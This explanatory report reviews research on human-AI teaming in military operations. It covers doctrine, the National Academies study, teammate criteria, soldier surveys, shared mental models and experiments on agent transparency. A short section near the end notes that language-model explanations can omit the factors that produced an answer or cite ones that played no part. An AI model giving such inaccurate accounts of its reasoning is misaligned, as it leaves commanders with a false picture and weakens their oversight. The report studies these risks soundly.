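# Human-AI Teaming in Military Operations: Research on Mutual Understanding, Trust and Co-Learning

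## Human-AI teams and the three phases of a military operation

In a military human-AI team, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems work together on a task such as flying a patrol, watching a stretch of coast or writing a plan. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force, defines a human-AI team as "one or more people and one or more AI systems" that need "collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion". The wording comes from a 2007 paper by Cuevas and colleagues.

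The definition does not require a robot. The best-known image of such a team is a fighter pilot directing a few cheap uncrewed aircraft (the "loyal wingman" idea). But Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, point out that people mostly deal with AI that has no body, such as programs that tag objects in surveillance footage. They want the US Department of Defense to count this as teaming too.

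Researchers use inconsistent terms for human-AI teaming. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, covers ten overlapping terms, including human-machine teaming, human-autonomy teaming and human-machine symbiosis. Readers can mostly treat the first two as synonyms for human-AI teaming. Researchers also disagree about whether software should be called a "teammate".

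### Commanders, staffs and courses of action

Command and control is the authority to direct forces and the processes and systems commanders use to exercise it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) assigns command to a single person, the commander, who sets the goal and is accountable for the result. Control means making sure that orders are carried out and that the operation changes course in time. The commander's staff does much of that work. These officers and specialists help the commander understand the situation, work out options, write orders and track progress. NATO says little about machines beyond stating that, despite automation, "responsibility and accountability for actions lies with the human".

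A course of action is a candidate plan for reaching the objective. Staffs prepare several, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out how they should screen them. Each candidate has to be feasible in the time and space available, worth the likely losses and expense, complete, suited to the mission, and different enough from the others to be worth comparing. The staff revises or drops any that fail.

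The staff then wargames the remaining plans. One side makes a move, the other reacts, the first side responds, and everyone stops to assess before the next cycle. Ideally, the staff tests each plan against both the most likely and the most dangerous adversary actions. According to NATO, the outcome shows where a plan's risks and opportunities lie but neither validates nor invalidates the plan. The staff then compares the plans against the commander's criteria and recommends one. The commander can accept it, change it, merge it with another or order a new one.

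### One operation from start to finish

Dividing a military operation into planning, execution and assessment is convenient, but NATO lists four activities (plan, prepare, execute, assess) and stresses that they overlap. The three-phase version counts preparation, such as rehearsals and inspections, as part of planning.

In an invented example, a flood and an armed group have together cut off a town, and a task force has three days to get forty relief trucks through. Its staff identifies three courses of action. The convoy could take the main road, which crosses a northern bridge and is quick but runs below hills that the group holds. It could take a longer southern track that is out of sight and fords the river. Or engineers could build a temporary bridge at night.

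During planning, an AI system could search days of drone footage for signs of the group, estimate time and fuel for each route, suggest a fourth option, or play the opponent in the wargame. It might rate the ford highest because its developers trained it on images from the dry season. An officer who knows the river might catch the mistake, but one who has had weeks of good advice from the system might not. Researchers call this automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not report it.

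The commander picks the southern track, and execution begins. Two uncrewed ground vehicles drive ahead of the trucks and stop at the ford because the water is too deep. Routing software could propose the northern bridge within seconds, but the staff would then have to check quickly whether the software had accounted for the hills. Someone must also have decided in advance whether the vehicles may halt, turn back or look for another crossing without human approval.

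During assessment, the staff checks whether the operation is going to plan and whether it is achieving what the commander wanted. The convoy has performed well if thirty-six trucks arrive, but its effectiveness depends on whether the clinic has medicine a week later. An AI system could gather reports, compare them with the forecast and flag the gaps. However, recovery is harder to measure than truck arrivals, and NATO cautions that assessment needs military judgement and "cannot become mechanistic". Assessment also begins during planning, when the staff carries out two of the four stages NATO describes (designing the assessment and planning what data to collect). An AI system that joined only after the convoy arrived would have to use measures that others had already chosen.

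### Automation, autonomy and decision support

The convoy uses automation, autonomy and decision support. The National Academies define automation as technology that performs a task without continuous input from an operator. A program that adds up fuel by a fixed formula is automation. Autonomous systems can respond to situations that their designers did not program or anticipate, so a ground vehicle that finds its own way round a landslide has some autonomy. Decision support software, such as the routing program, analyses information or proposes options, but a person makes the decision.

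Decision support describes who decides, and the software behind it can be far more sophisticated than anything in the vehicle, so these categories are not ranked by sophistication. Autonomy can also mean freedom to act, and for that sense the National Academies suggest asking "autonomy from whom" and "autonomy to do what". This freedom does not depend on intelligence. A spacecraft that enters safe mode by itself has high autonomy for that act, even if the mechanism is simple, while a soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action.

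The committee treated AI as a highly capable form of automation for perceptual and cognitive tasks. This let the committee draw on about forty years of research on people and automation, most of which predates the AI systems in question.

### Who does the research, and who pays

Research on human-AI teams draws on several fields, the oldest of which is team psychology. Researchers have studied military teams in the field since the 1950s and 1960s, as well as crews on nuclear submarines and at Antarctic stations, where small groups depend on each other for months. This work established the idea that team members have distinct roles and need one another, and that a team's performance can't be calculated by adding up its members' individual performance. Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, contributed research on operators who supervise automation, and robotics contributed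 machines to team with. More recently, human-computer interaction researchers have taken up the subject. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers built small mixed teams and studied how they collaborate.

Defence laboratories fund this work and take part in it. The survey by Chen and colleagues has two co-authors at the US Army Research Laboratory. The technology arm of the Swiss defence department commissioned *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) to explain why armed forces want human-machine teams.

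"Human-AI Teaming in Military Operations" begins its case for teams with equipment losses. Ukraine was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month, and no army can replace tanks and jets at anything like that rate, so forces want large numbers of cheap machines. Operating many machines at once can overload people, so forces have reason to make the machines more autonomous, and an autonomous machine can also survive where communications fail. Commanders also hope to speed up operations and to send machines where they would otherwise send soldiers. But people are still needed in the team because these systems fail in surprising ways, adversaries can fool them, and there is strong ethical pressure to keep people involved in the use of deadly force. If AI systems became much more dependable, the practical reasons for keeping people in the team would weaken, but the ethical reason would remain.

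### The 2022 National Academies study

The human performance wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory requested the study. The laboratory was worried that existing research might not be good enough to guide the design of future systems. An independent committee of eleven had nine months from May 2021 to review the literature, hold a workshop and set research priorities. It focused mainly on multi-domain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

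The National Academies committee's central conclusion is that a human-AI team will do better than people or AI alone only if people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

Those conditions reflect a discouraging record of people overseeing automation. Operators often misunderstand what an automated system is doing, even after long experience with it. When it runs well, they get bored or turn to other work, and then a burst of activity overwhelms them. They notice and understand faults more slowly than people who do the job by hand, and their manual skills fade. They are also more likely to make an error if the system has recommended it. The committee therefore wrote that humans "cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations". This is probably the study's most awkward conclusion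 for armed forces, since the safeguard they usually offer is that "a person makes the final decision".

The committee nonetheless found value in treating people and AI as a team, and held that the human should generally have authority. It listed 57 research objectives spanning fifteen years and called them prerequisites for introducing AI safely into critical operations. The near-term objectives alone run to about 2027, but armed forces are already introducing AI into such operations.

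The study's four conditions are expert judgement, drawn largely from related research, and no experiment varied all four and measured the result. Its account of AI is also dated. The committee said many algorithms struggle with natural language, which is no longer a fair description of leading models, and its forecast that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2021. Its findings about people rest on decades of observation, and better AI does not obviously change them, because operators have even less reason to keep watching a system that is right more often.

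### Kinds of evidence and how far they carry

In a laboratory simulation, volunteers work through a game-like task with an AI partner while the researchers vary one thing, such as how often the partner errs or whether it explains itself. This is the best way to establish cause and effect, and most of the evidence comes from such simulations. Chen and colleagues report that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of human-autonomy teams and found that most were lab-based, with limited real-world applicability.

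Exercises have the opposite problem, because they use real crews and equipment but seldom include a comparison group. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the US Navy's Task Force 59 demonstrated human-machine teaming at a maritime exercise in February 2025. Such a demonstration shows that the equipment can work, but not whether the crews did better with it than they would have without it.

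Nurkin and Siegel used interviews and workshops for their report. These methods show what practitioners want and fear, but they are a weaker guide to behaviour, because people do not always know how much they rely on a machine. Computer models replace the human members with equations or simulated agents, so a researcher can run thousands of missions, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions. NATO likewise notes that the quality of the trends indicated by planners' mathematical models depends on the quality of the initial factors. Conceptual papers report no trials, so their frameworks are best read as sets of hypotheses. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024), for instance, proposes a framework as a foundation for later research.

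Many laboratory volunteers are students with perhaps an hour of practice, and they differ from trained crews in important ways. A US Army handbook on staff planning notes that staffs consistently do better at the Army's training centres when they have practised the planning process beforehand, although this doesn't prove that practice was the cause, because keener staffs may practise more. If preparation makes that much difference among professionals, results from students can't be assumed to hold for a brigade headquarters. Combat also adds fear, fatigue, rank and an enemy trying to deceive the system.

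An effect found in a simplified game is more likely to keep its direction than its size in real operations. Researchers studying automation have long found that people follow wrong advice from a generally reliable machine, and there is little reason to think soldiers are different. But we cannot tell from a simplified game how often soldiers would follow such advice after months with the same system and with lives at stake.

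The AI partners in these experiments are another problem. In most studies before 2025, the partner was a script, a narrow program built for one task, or a hidden person whom the volunteers believed to be a machine (the "Wizard of Oz" method). A script makes its mistakes at preset times. A hidden person understands context and ordinary speech, so the Wizard of Oz method shows how people treat a partner they believe is artificial, but very little about how a real system would behave.

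Armed forces now use general-purpose language models, which handle almost any request but fail in ways that are hard to predict. According to Nurkin and Siegel, a US Marine Corps school was already using wargames in 2023 to explore how such models could help planners. The models combined information on subjects ranging from regional trade to the dynamics of a single country, and the planners used it to refine their courses of action. A planner who asks a language model about both a river crossing and an adversary's politics has no single error rate to learn, whereas an experiment with a scripted partner can set the error rate in advance and test whether people's trust comes to match it.

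## When an AI system counts as a teammate and not a tool

A planner who consults a language model about a river crossing might be working with a teammate or just using a tool. Researchers have proposed several tests for telling the two apart, but the tests give conflicting results for some military systems, as four examples show.

A missile-warning display detects a launch and shows the crew where the missile is coming from. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, such as the one on the F-16 fighter, compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is seconds away and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level and climbs. A language model can draft a staff estimate, a staff section's assessment of how its field, such as supply or intelligence, affects the mission. An uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft can carry sensors or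 weapons.

### A distinct role and some freedom to act

For their review of human-autonomy teams, O'Neill and colleagues set criteria for which experiments involved a team. McNeese restates these criteria in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. Two or more members must work interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency. A role means a job that a person would otherwise have to do, and agency means that the system can start things and make choices without waiting for instructions. O'Neill and colleagues add that, however capable the software is, the group is a human-autonomy team only if the people in it recognise the system as a member.

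O'Neill and colleagues judged a system's agency on a ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, and counted a system as a possible teammate only from level five upwards. At levels two to four, a machine only offers or narrows down options. At level five it proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to object. From level seven upwards it acts by itself and at most reports what it did.

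The missile-warning display only supplies information, so it falls short. If engineers connected the same sensor to the flare dispenser and set it to release flares unless the crew intervened, the system would rise to level six without becoming more intelligent.

Collision avoidance is already at about level six, since it acts unless the pilot overrides it. Its role makes it a weaker candidate for a teammate, because no air force would put a second person in a single-seat jet just to pull up before a crash. Pilots may well think of the system the way drivers think of anti-lock brakes.

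The language model does writing that an officer would otherwise do. In Defense One (2025), an organiser of experiments at Marine Corps University reports that even basic language models sped up staff estimates, and predicts the end of traditional staff roles. Speeding up staff work doesn't by itself make a model a teammate, since a calculator does that too. A model that only answers prompts is a tool on this scale. One that watches incoming reports and circulates a revised estimate unprompted has a much better claim to being a teammate. The uncrewed aircraft has the best claim of the four, because flying as a wingman is a pilot's job, and the aircraft can do much of it without step-by-step control.

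Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) object in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* that the automation scale is too crude for complex interactions between people and machines. They also think the emphasis on what the technology can do draws attention away from the mutual support expected in a team.

Other researchers use the word "team" far more loosely. ARLIS (2021), a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes a human-AI team of disaster planners and a software dashboard that projects further destruction. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (2026) gives four example teams, one of which is a person choosing a show with a Netflix-style recommender. By that standard, a pilot and a missile-warning display would also count as a team.

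### Hard and soft interdependence

Most definitions of a team mention interdependence, but few say what it is. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work with people, starts from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. Someone who lacks some of it is dependent. The paper defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage "required (hard) or opportunistic (soft) dependencies" in work they do together.

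A robot that can lift no more than 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier, which is a hard dependence. Soft interdependence involves optional help, such as a warning to watch your step or a remark that it has started to rain. Based on their own observations rather than a measured comparison, Johnson and colleagues suspect that managing soft interdependence well separates great teams from good ones.

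They criticize the older habit of dividing a job into tasks and giving each task to either the person or the machine. This hides the need for coordination, even though the hard part of working together is often a task that both parties share. In their method, the designer considers several ways of doing each task and, for each way, rates how well the main performer could manage alone and then what every other team member could add.

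An officer can write the staff estimate alone, so a model that helps mainly adds speed. The model could also write the draft, but not reliably, so the officer would check it for errors. Interdependence is soft in both arrangements, but they call for different designs, because an officer who is writing needs quick answers and one who is checking needs to see where each claim came from. The model also has a hard dependence on the staff for anything outside its data, such as what the commander said that morning.

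Fixing one dependence can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog to help with navigation and then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a pilot who gains an uncrewed aircraft's sensors must also direct that aircraft, and this extra work is easy to overlook when counting the benefits.

Interdependence, however, is a very weak test of whether a system is a teammate. The missile-warning display passes, because a crew may have no other means of detecting a missile from behind, and the display is useless unless someone acts on it. Collision avoidance also passes, because an unconscious pilot, unlike a distracted one, could not recover without it. Johnson and colleagues illustrate interdependence with a railway engine and a cargo car, although a cargo car is clearly not a teammate. O'Neill and colleagues therefore treat interdependence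 as necessary but not sufficient.

### Observable, predictable and directable

Another approach starts from how people coordinate well. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to make coordination easier and prevent it from breaking down. The parties agree to align their goals to some degree. Each also helps maintain their common ground (the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share) and repair it when it fails.

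Klein and colleagues also drew up ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Johnson and colleagues grouped eight of them under three requirements:

- **Observability** means that a member makes the relevant parts of its own status, and of what it knows about the team, task and surroundings, visible to others.
- **Predictability** means that others can rely on a member's actions when they plan their own.
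- **Directability** means that members can influence each other's behaviour, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three run both ways, so a good partner must also be able to read signals, anticipate others and take direction.

Collision avoidance does surprisingly well here, because the pilot can learn when it will act and can override it. But it works only from the flight path and has no information about the pilot. The missile-warning display is harder to classify. The crew can do little to direct it, but it directs the crew under this broad definition, which counts a warning as direction.

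The language model is the easiest of the four to direct, because an officer can ask for changes in ordinary words, but the hardest to predict. The pilot of the uncrewed aircraft needs a radio link to see the aircraft's status and to redirect it. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot loses both abilities, and the crew can rely only on the aircraft behaving predictably, as agreed before take-off.

A simple safety device can therefore score better on the three requirements than a language model that holds a conversation. That result makes more sense if the requirements describe a *good* partner rather than determine whether something is a partner at all. Johnson and colleagues meant them as a guide for designers, who should aim for enough of each rather than the maximum, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. Their main example is their own entry in a simulated robotics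 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with twenty-six teams from eight countries. A contest can show that a method is workable, but this one can't isolate the method's effect because the entries differed in so many ways.

### The argument for the teammate framing

People who call AI systems teammates usually argue from shared goals. For example, a staff and its software are both working to get the same convoy through, so they should coordinate as a team would. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) reject the premise that people and machines share goals in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaborators have comparable standing, including a capacity for intention and moral responsibility, whereas people always choose a machine's ends.

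Soldiers also pursue ends that somebody else has chosen, so this can't be the whole difference. But a soldier can see that a task no longer serves the commander's purpose, and can refuse an unlawful order. A more practical reply is to work on design issues that can be addressed without deciding whether software has goals of its own. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, derives such issues from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity, including how a system should ask for help, offer it and make itself intelligible.

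Supporters also hold that an AI system can do a team member's share of the work. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a machine can't share responsibility. He wants engineers to build powerful tools that people control, and he wants people to answer for the results. The Internet Governance Project's *From Substitution to Augmentation* (2025) similarly objects that talk of teaming treats humans and machines as symmetric. It argues that new technology has historically mostly replaced older technology and extended what soldiers could do.

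The usual reply is that teammates need not be equals. A military team has ranks, and a person can outrank the machine. Johnson and colleagues call their approach symmetric, but they mean that designers should ask the same questions about both partners, not that both have the same abilities. The reply addresses the objection about symmetry better than the one about responsibility, because a junior soldier has less authority than a commander but can still be held to account. A later section discusses who is responsible for a joint decision.

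The argument also assumes that lessons from human teams carry over to human-AI teams. The National Academies' list of the elements of a team includes interdependent roles, common understandings and mutual trust. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, go further and treat the social elements of human teams as central to mixed teams. Groom and Nass challenged this assumption in 2007, arguing that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may prove untrustworthy and human teams will reject them.

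Part of that objection is out of date, because current language models can discuss a plan and the robots of 2007 could not. Still, fluent conversation doesn't show that a model represents the task or its partners as a person would, nor does it give the model a stake in the outcome. Defenders can reply that a partner needs only enough understanding to do its job. That is plausible for an AI wingman told to hold formation, but much less so for an AI adviser on an adversary's politics.

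Some evidence supports the last claim in the argument, that people work better with a machine they see as a teammate. Walliser and colleagues found that people tended to perform worse when they regarded the system as a tool. In an earlier experiment, Nass and colleagues (1996) varied whether a person and a computer were interdependent. Interdependent participants saw the computer as more like themselves, rated its information more highly and conformed to it more.

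This result, which supporters cite as a success, is also the best reason for worry. People deferred more to the computer when the experimenters changed their relationship to it, even though it was no more competent. In a headquarters, staff could accept a bad estimate because it came from "one of the team". James Johnson, in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, expects anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in machines, to play a critical role when soldiers and AI systems work together in tactical operations.

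*Saving Private Robot*, a position paper on mixed teams of soldiers and artificial agents, argues that people anthropomorphise machines spontaneously. It recommends that armed forces understand this habit and design around it, since it is hard to prevent and not always harmful. If that is right, banning the word "teammate" would achieve little, but it doesn't follow that armed forces should encourage the habit. The advice to make systems observable, predictable and directable applies equally well to something everyone calls a tool, so the label "teammate" is hard to justify on design grounds alone.

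### What soldiers say they want

Soldiers seem unpersuaded by the label "teammate". *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed soldiers, mostly American, at US Army exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. Eighty-eight answered fifteen open questions about lethal autonomous weapons, and 140 rated ten statements about robots on the battlefield. Two smaller groups, of 22 and 10, stated how high an AI system's confidence level would have to be before they acted on its report.

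Respondents generally encouraged the development of such weapons and expected them to make units more lethal, improve survival and reduce workload. They did not regard the weapons as possible "battle buddies", teammates or substitutes for human fighters. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports a similar finding in civilian workplaces, where people tend to view AI as a subordinate. O'Neill and colleagues use a definition that requires people to recognise the machine as a team member, so a unit could fight alongside capable autonomous vehicles for months without counting as a human-autonomy team.

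Yet the soldiers asked for much of what Johnson and colleagues ask of a good partner. They wanted a system to show its status, its conclusions and how it reached them, and they wanted control throughout an engagement, including an emergency stop. They also wanted to know how it had performed on similar missions, preferably from their own experience with it in bad conditions, which would help them predict its behavior. Respondents hoped the system would reduce their work, but also indicated that they would have to stay close to it and watch it more carefully.

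*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) reports from the same surveys that soldiers wanted machines for scouting, carrying loads, covering fire and route clearance, where the machine would go first through dangerous ground to reduce the risk to the people behind. They most often asked for a system that was simple and reliable and didn't slow the unit down, and one piece of advice to engineers was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me." Many preferred joysticks and screens and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle.

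These surveys concern weapons, and soldiers may be less willing to call a weapon a teammate than they would be with a planning aid. Mezzacappa and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions were hard to read, that the surveys should have separated semi-autonomous from fully autonomous systems, and that many answers were speculation about equipment the soldiers had never used.

Interviews about a less lethal job, route reconnaissance, drew a more favorable response. This work involves scouting unfamiliar ground for enemy forces and roadside bombs. Eighteen active-duty soldiers with experience of it, interviewed for a 2025 doctoral dissertation, said they would trust an AI teammate more if it communicated clearly, explained its decisions and sent timely updates. They also wanted it to supply critical information that helped them decide when time was short. However, it was the researcher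 who framed the AI as a teammate, and a very good tool could also provide the help the soldiers described.

People don't necessarily accept a machine as soon as they see it. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an exercise in which researchers introduced cadets to Spot, a four-legged robot, with only a couple of minutes' explanation, and let them decide whether and how to use it. The cadets laughed, and many could not imagine the "bright yellow thing" ever being fit for combat. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which reports an experiment on the attitudes of US service members, also finds that they can be sceptical of operating beside AI-enhanced systems. Their willingness to do so depended on technical and operational considerations and on how the systems would be overseen.

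## What mutual understanding between soldiers and AI systems consists of

Much of what soldiers asked for in the US Army surveys would help them understand the AI. Mutual understanding also requires the AI to understand the soldiers. A system that can't recognize what they are trying to do, what they already know or how busy they are will often send them the wrong information, or send it at the wrong time. Huang et al. (2023) describe an experiment in which a synthetic pilot in a simulated drone crew failed to anticipate what its human teammates needed to know, and the team did worse.

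### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Researchers use four terms for what team members know about their work and about each other, and often don't distinguish between them. For example, *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) lists "common ground" and "shared mental model" as names for the same notion. The differences matter because gaps in each kind of knowledge need different remedies. More training can fix a poor shared mental model, but it can't keep a team up to date on events such as a bridge collapsing ten minutes ago.

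- **Shared mental model.** A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain and predict it. Members share one when their models of the task, the team and each other are compatible. The models needn't be identical, and members mostly build them before the mission.
- **Shared situation awareness.** This is agreement about the state of the mission at a given moment. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides one person's situation awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Two people can agree on what they see and still disagree on what it means.
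- **Common ground.** Shared knowledge counts as common ground only if the members also know that they share it. If two people have each read the same message but neither knows that the other has, the message isn't yet part of their common ground.
- **Theory of mind.** This is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or intends, usually from what they do. It belongs to one member and requires no agreement at all.

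DARPA (2019) distinguished theory of mind from shared mental models when it announced a research programme on machine social skills. People use theory of mind to infer what a teammate is thinking, while a team builds a shared mental model by aligning its members' understanding of the surroundings, the team and the strategy. Van den Bosch and colleagues doubt that "theory of mind" is the right term for software, because it is hard to imagine software having a mind. For an AI system, the term need only mean that the system keeps some representation of what its partner knows or wants.

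### A patrol that agrees and is wrong

Soldiers can have a shared mental model without having shared situation awareness. In an invented example, a sergeant, a corporal and a scouting robot are heading for a village across a river. The soldiers have trained together for a year, and both know that the patrol regroups at the last bend if the footbridge is out. The corporal, who is ahead with the robot, sees that the bridge has collapsed, but the sergeant is behind a hill and thinks it is still standing.

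The robot then marks the bridge as down on the sergeant's tablet. The patrol now has shared situation awareness, because everyone has the same information about the river. But the collapsed bridge isn't yet common ground, because the corporal doesn't know that the sergeant has seen the message, so he spends several minutes trying to reach the sergeant by radio.

The sergeant expects the robot to wait at the bank, as a soldier would, but its software makes it look for another crossing, and it drives off downstream. The sergeant and the robot have the same information about the bridge but incompatible models of what should happen next. If the corporal notices the sergeant staring at the empty bank and guesses that nobody told him about the rerouting rule, the corporal is using theory of mind. The guess is useful because the two soldiers don't know the same things.

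Now suppose that the robot has a map from before the flood and a fogged camera, so the tablet shows the bridge intact when it is actually gone. Both soldiers check the tablet, agree that the bridge is there, and are about to walk to it. Their agreement doesn't confirm that the bridge exists, because they both relied on the same source.

Armies already have routines for checking understanding. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, describe two. In a confirmation brief, subordinate leaders restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, including routes, risks and timings. Madison and colleagues link the lack of face-to-face briefings at the 2003 Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq to the confusion in which an A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a Marine unit.

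A language model could probably pass a confirmation brief by paraphrasing the order. A back brief is a harder test because the commander can look for steps that don't fit. But neither briefing will reveal an error the commander shares, such as the bridge on the old map.

### What the AI system should show people

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of what an AI system should show its human partner. They took Endsley's three levels and worked out what information a person would need to perceive, comprehend and project the behaviour of the system itself. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out the model and reviews experiments based on it. For the robot at the river, the levels might look like this:

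- **Level 1** covers the system's current state, goals and plans: "Heading downstream to the second crossing."
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "The footbridge is down. The second crossing is the nearest one wide enough for this vehicle."
- **Level 3** covers its predictions, their likelihood and any uncertainty: "Arrival in 25 minutes with 40% battery. Water depth uncertain."

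In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but in the transparency model the levels are independent. A designer could therefore show the plan and the predicted result without the reasons, as Chen and colleagues suggested for when time is short. Nobody had tested this idea when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the experiments for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*.

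### The squad robot experiment

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had sixty participants watch for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays, in varying order. The basic display showed the robot's status, and the other three added in turn its main reason for acting, its predictions and its uncertainty.

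When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. They knew what it was doing equally well with every display. They predicted what would happen next better when the display included the robot's predictions than with either simpler display. Adding uncertainty markings didn't improve results further, and workload didn't differ detectably between displays.

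The results on *why* the robot acted support the model less well. Participants understood the robot's reasons better when they saw both its reasons and its predictions than when they saw only its reasons. But Bhaskara reports no other differences, so neither display clearly beat the basic one on this question. Showing people a reason evidently didn't guarantee that they took it in. The effects were also modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in scores.

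### Choosing plans for several uncrewed vehicles

The US Department of Defense's IMPACT project developed software to help one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. In a laboratory study for the project, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students chose between two plans for each mission. An AI agent recommended one plan and offered the other as a backup. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent recommended the wrong plan because it had not accounted for information such as new intelligence or the commander's intent.

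Bhaskara reports accuracy figures for the two richer displays and the improvement at each step, from which the basic display's figures can be calculated.

| What the agent showed | Accepted its plan when it was right | Rejected its plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

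Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. With the basic display, participants were right on about 68% of missions, so their judgement added very little. With the fullest display they were right on about 86%. Neither their workload nor their response time went up.

Reasons alone accounted for most of the increase in people's acceptance of good advice. Uncertainty information mattered more for rejecting bad advice, perhaps because a note that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain, for example, helped participants see what to check. Participants had also received the intelligence that the agent had missed, which helped them see what its reasons left out. An explanation can't help in this way if the person is missing the same information as the agent, as both soldiers were when they trusted the old map.

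Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a modified interface that separated predictions from uncertainty. Again, performance was highest with the fullest display and workload didn't rise, but this time participants took longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which describes the design and testing of such an interface, found that people seemed to rate it as less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though they performed better. A few extra seconds matter little to staff comparing plans for tomorrow's convoy, but they could be a serious problem for a crew under fire.

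### When more explanation makes things worse

Experiments by Wright and colleagues suggest that designers should not simply show as much as possible, which conflicts with the planning studies. Participants guided a convoy of vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One version of the agent gave no reason, another gave a reason such as dense fog ahead, and a third also stated how old the information was.

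In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Giving them a reason reduced automation bias and improved their choices. But participants who were also given the age of the report did about as badly as those given no reason, because "Dense fog, one hour" left them to guess whether the fog had cleared or got worse.

In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes. This time, explanations helped little and seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. If an operator can already see why a route is bad, the system's explanation may only add to what they have to read.

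Bhaskara also describes an earlier route-planning study by Wright and colleagues in which participants directed soldiers and a robot. Those who saw the reasons behind the suggested routes used less fuel than those who saw only the routes. But participants who also received predictions used more fuel than those who had only the reasons.

More explanation does not always give better understanding. One clear and relevant reason usually helps, and information about uncertainty can help people catch errors, but further detail may help or hurt, so designers should test it on the actual task. Of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, only the squad robot study measured situation awareness, and none checked whether people had formed a more accurate mental model of the system. People made better decisions in the planning studies, which is probably what a commander cares about most, but they can do that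 by reacting to a warning sign without understanding the system any better.

### Explanations written by language models

None of these experiments used explanations written by a language model. In the study by Mercado and colleagues, the information supporting each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language model's explanation is not guaranteed to be accurate, since it can omit the factors that produced the answer or include ones that played no part in it. For example, its explanation for recommending a river crossing might mention the water level because planners normally do, even if the model had no data on it.

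This makes it doubtful that the earlier results apply. An accurate reason can help a person spot what the system missed, but an invented one may lead them to conclude that the system considered something it didn't, leaving them with a worse mental model than if they had read nothing. Longer explanations add to the risk because they have room for more details like the age of the fog report, which was enough to cancel the benefit of a reason, and any of these could have the same effect.

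One advantage of language models is that people can ask them questions. Designers of the older displays had to decide in advance how much to show everyone, whereas a planner can ask a language model about one assumption and ignore the rest. The planner can also test a stated reason. If the model attributes its choice to the water level, the planner can supply a different level and see whether the recommendation changes. This is better evidence than a second, longer explanation, though one test won't reveal everything that influenced the answer.

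### How an AI system works out what people know and want

An AI system can't observe a person's goals or knowledge, so it has to infer them from behaviour. It starts with several possibilities, estimates how likely the observed action would be under each, and shifts its belief towards the possibilities that fit. Bayes' rule expresses this as

P(knowledge | action) ∝ P(action | knowledge) × P(knowledge),

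where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

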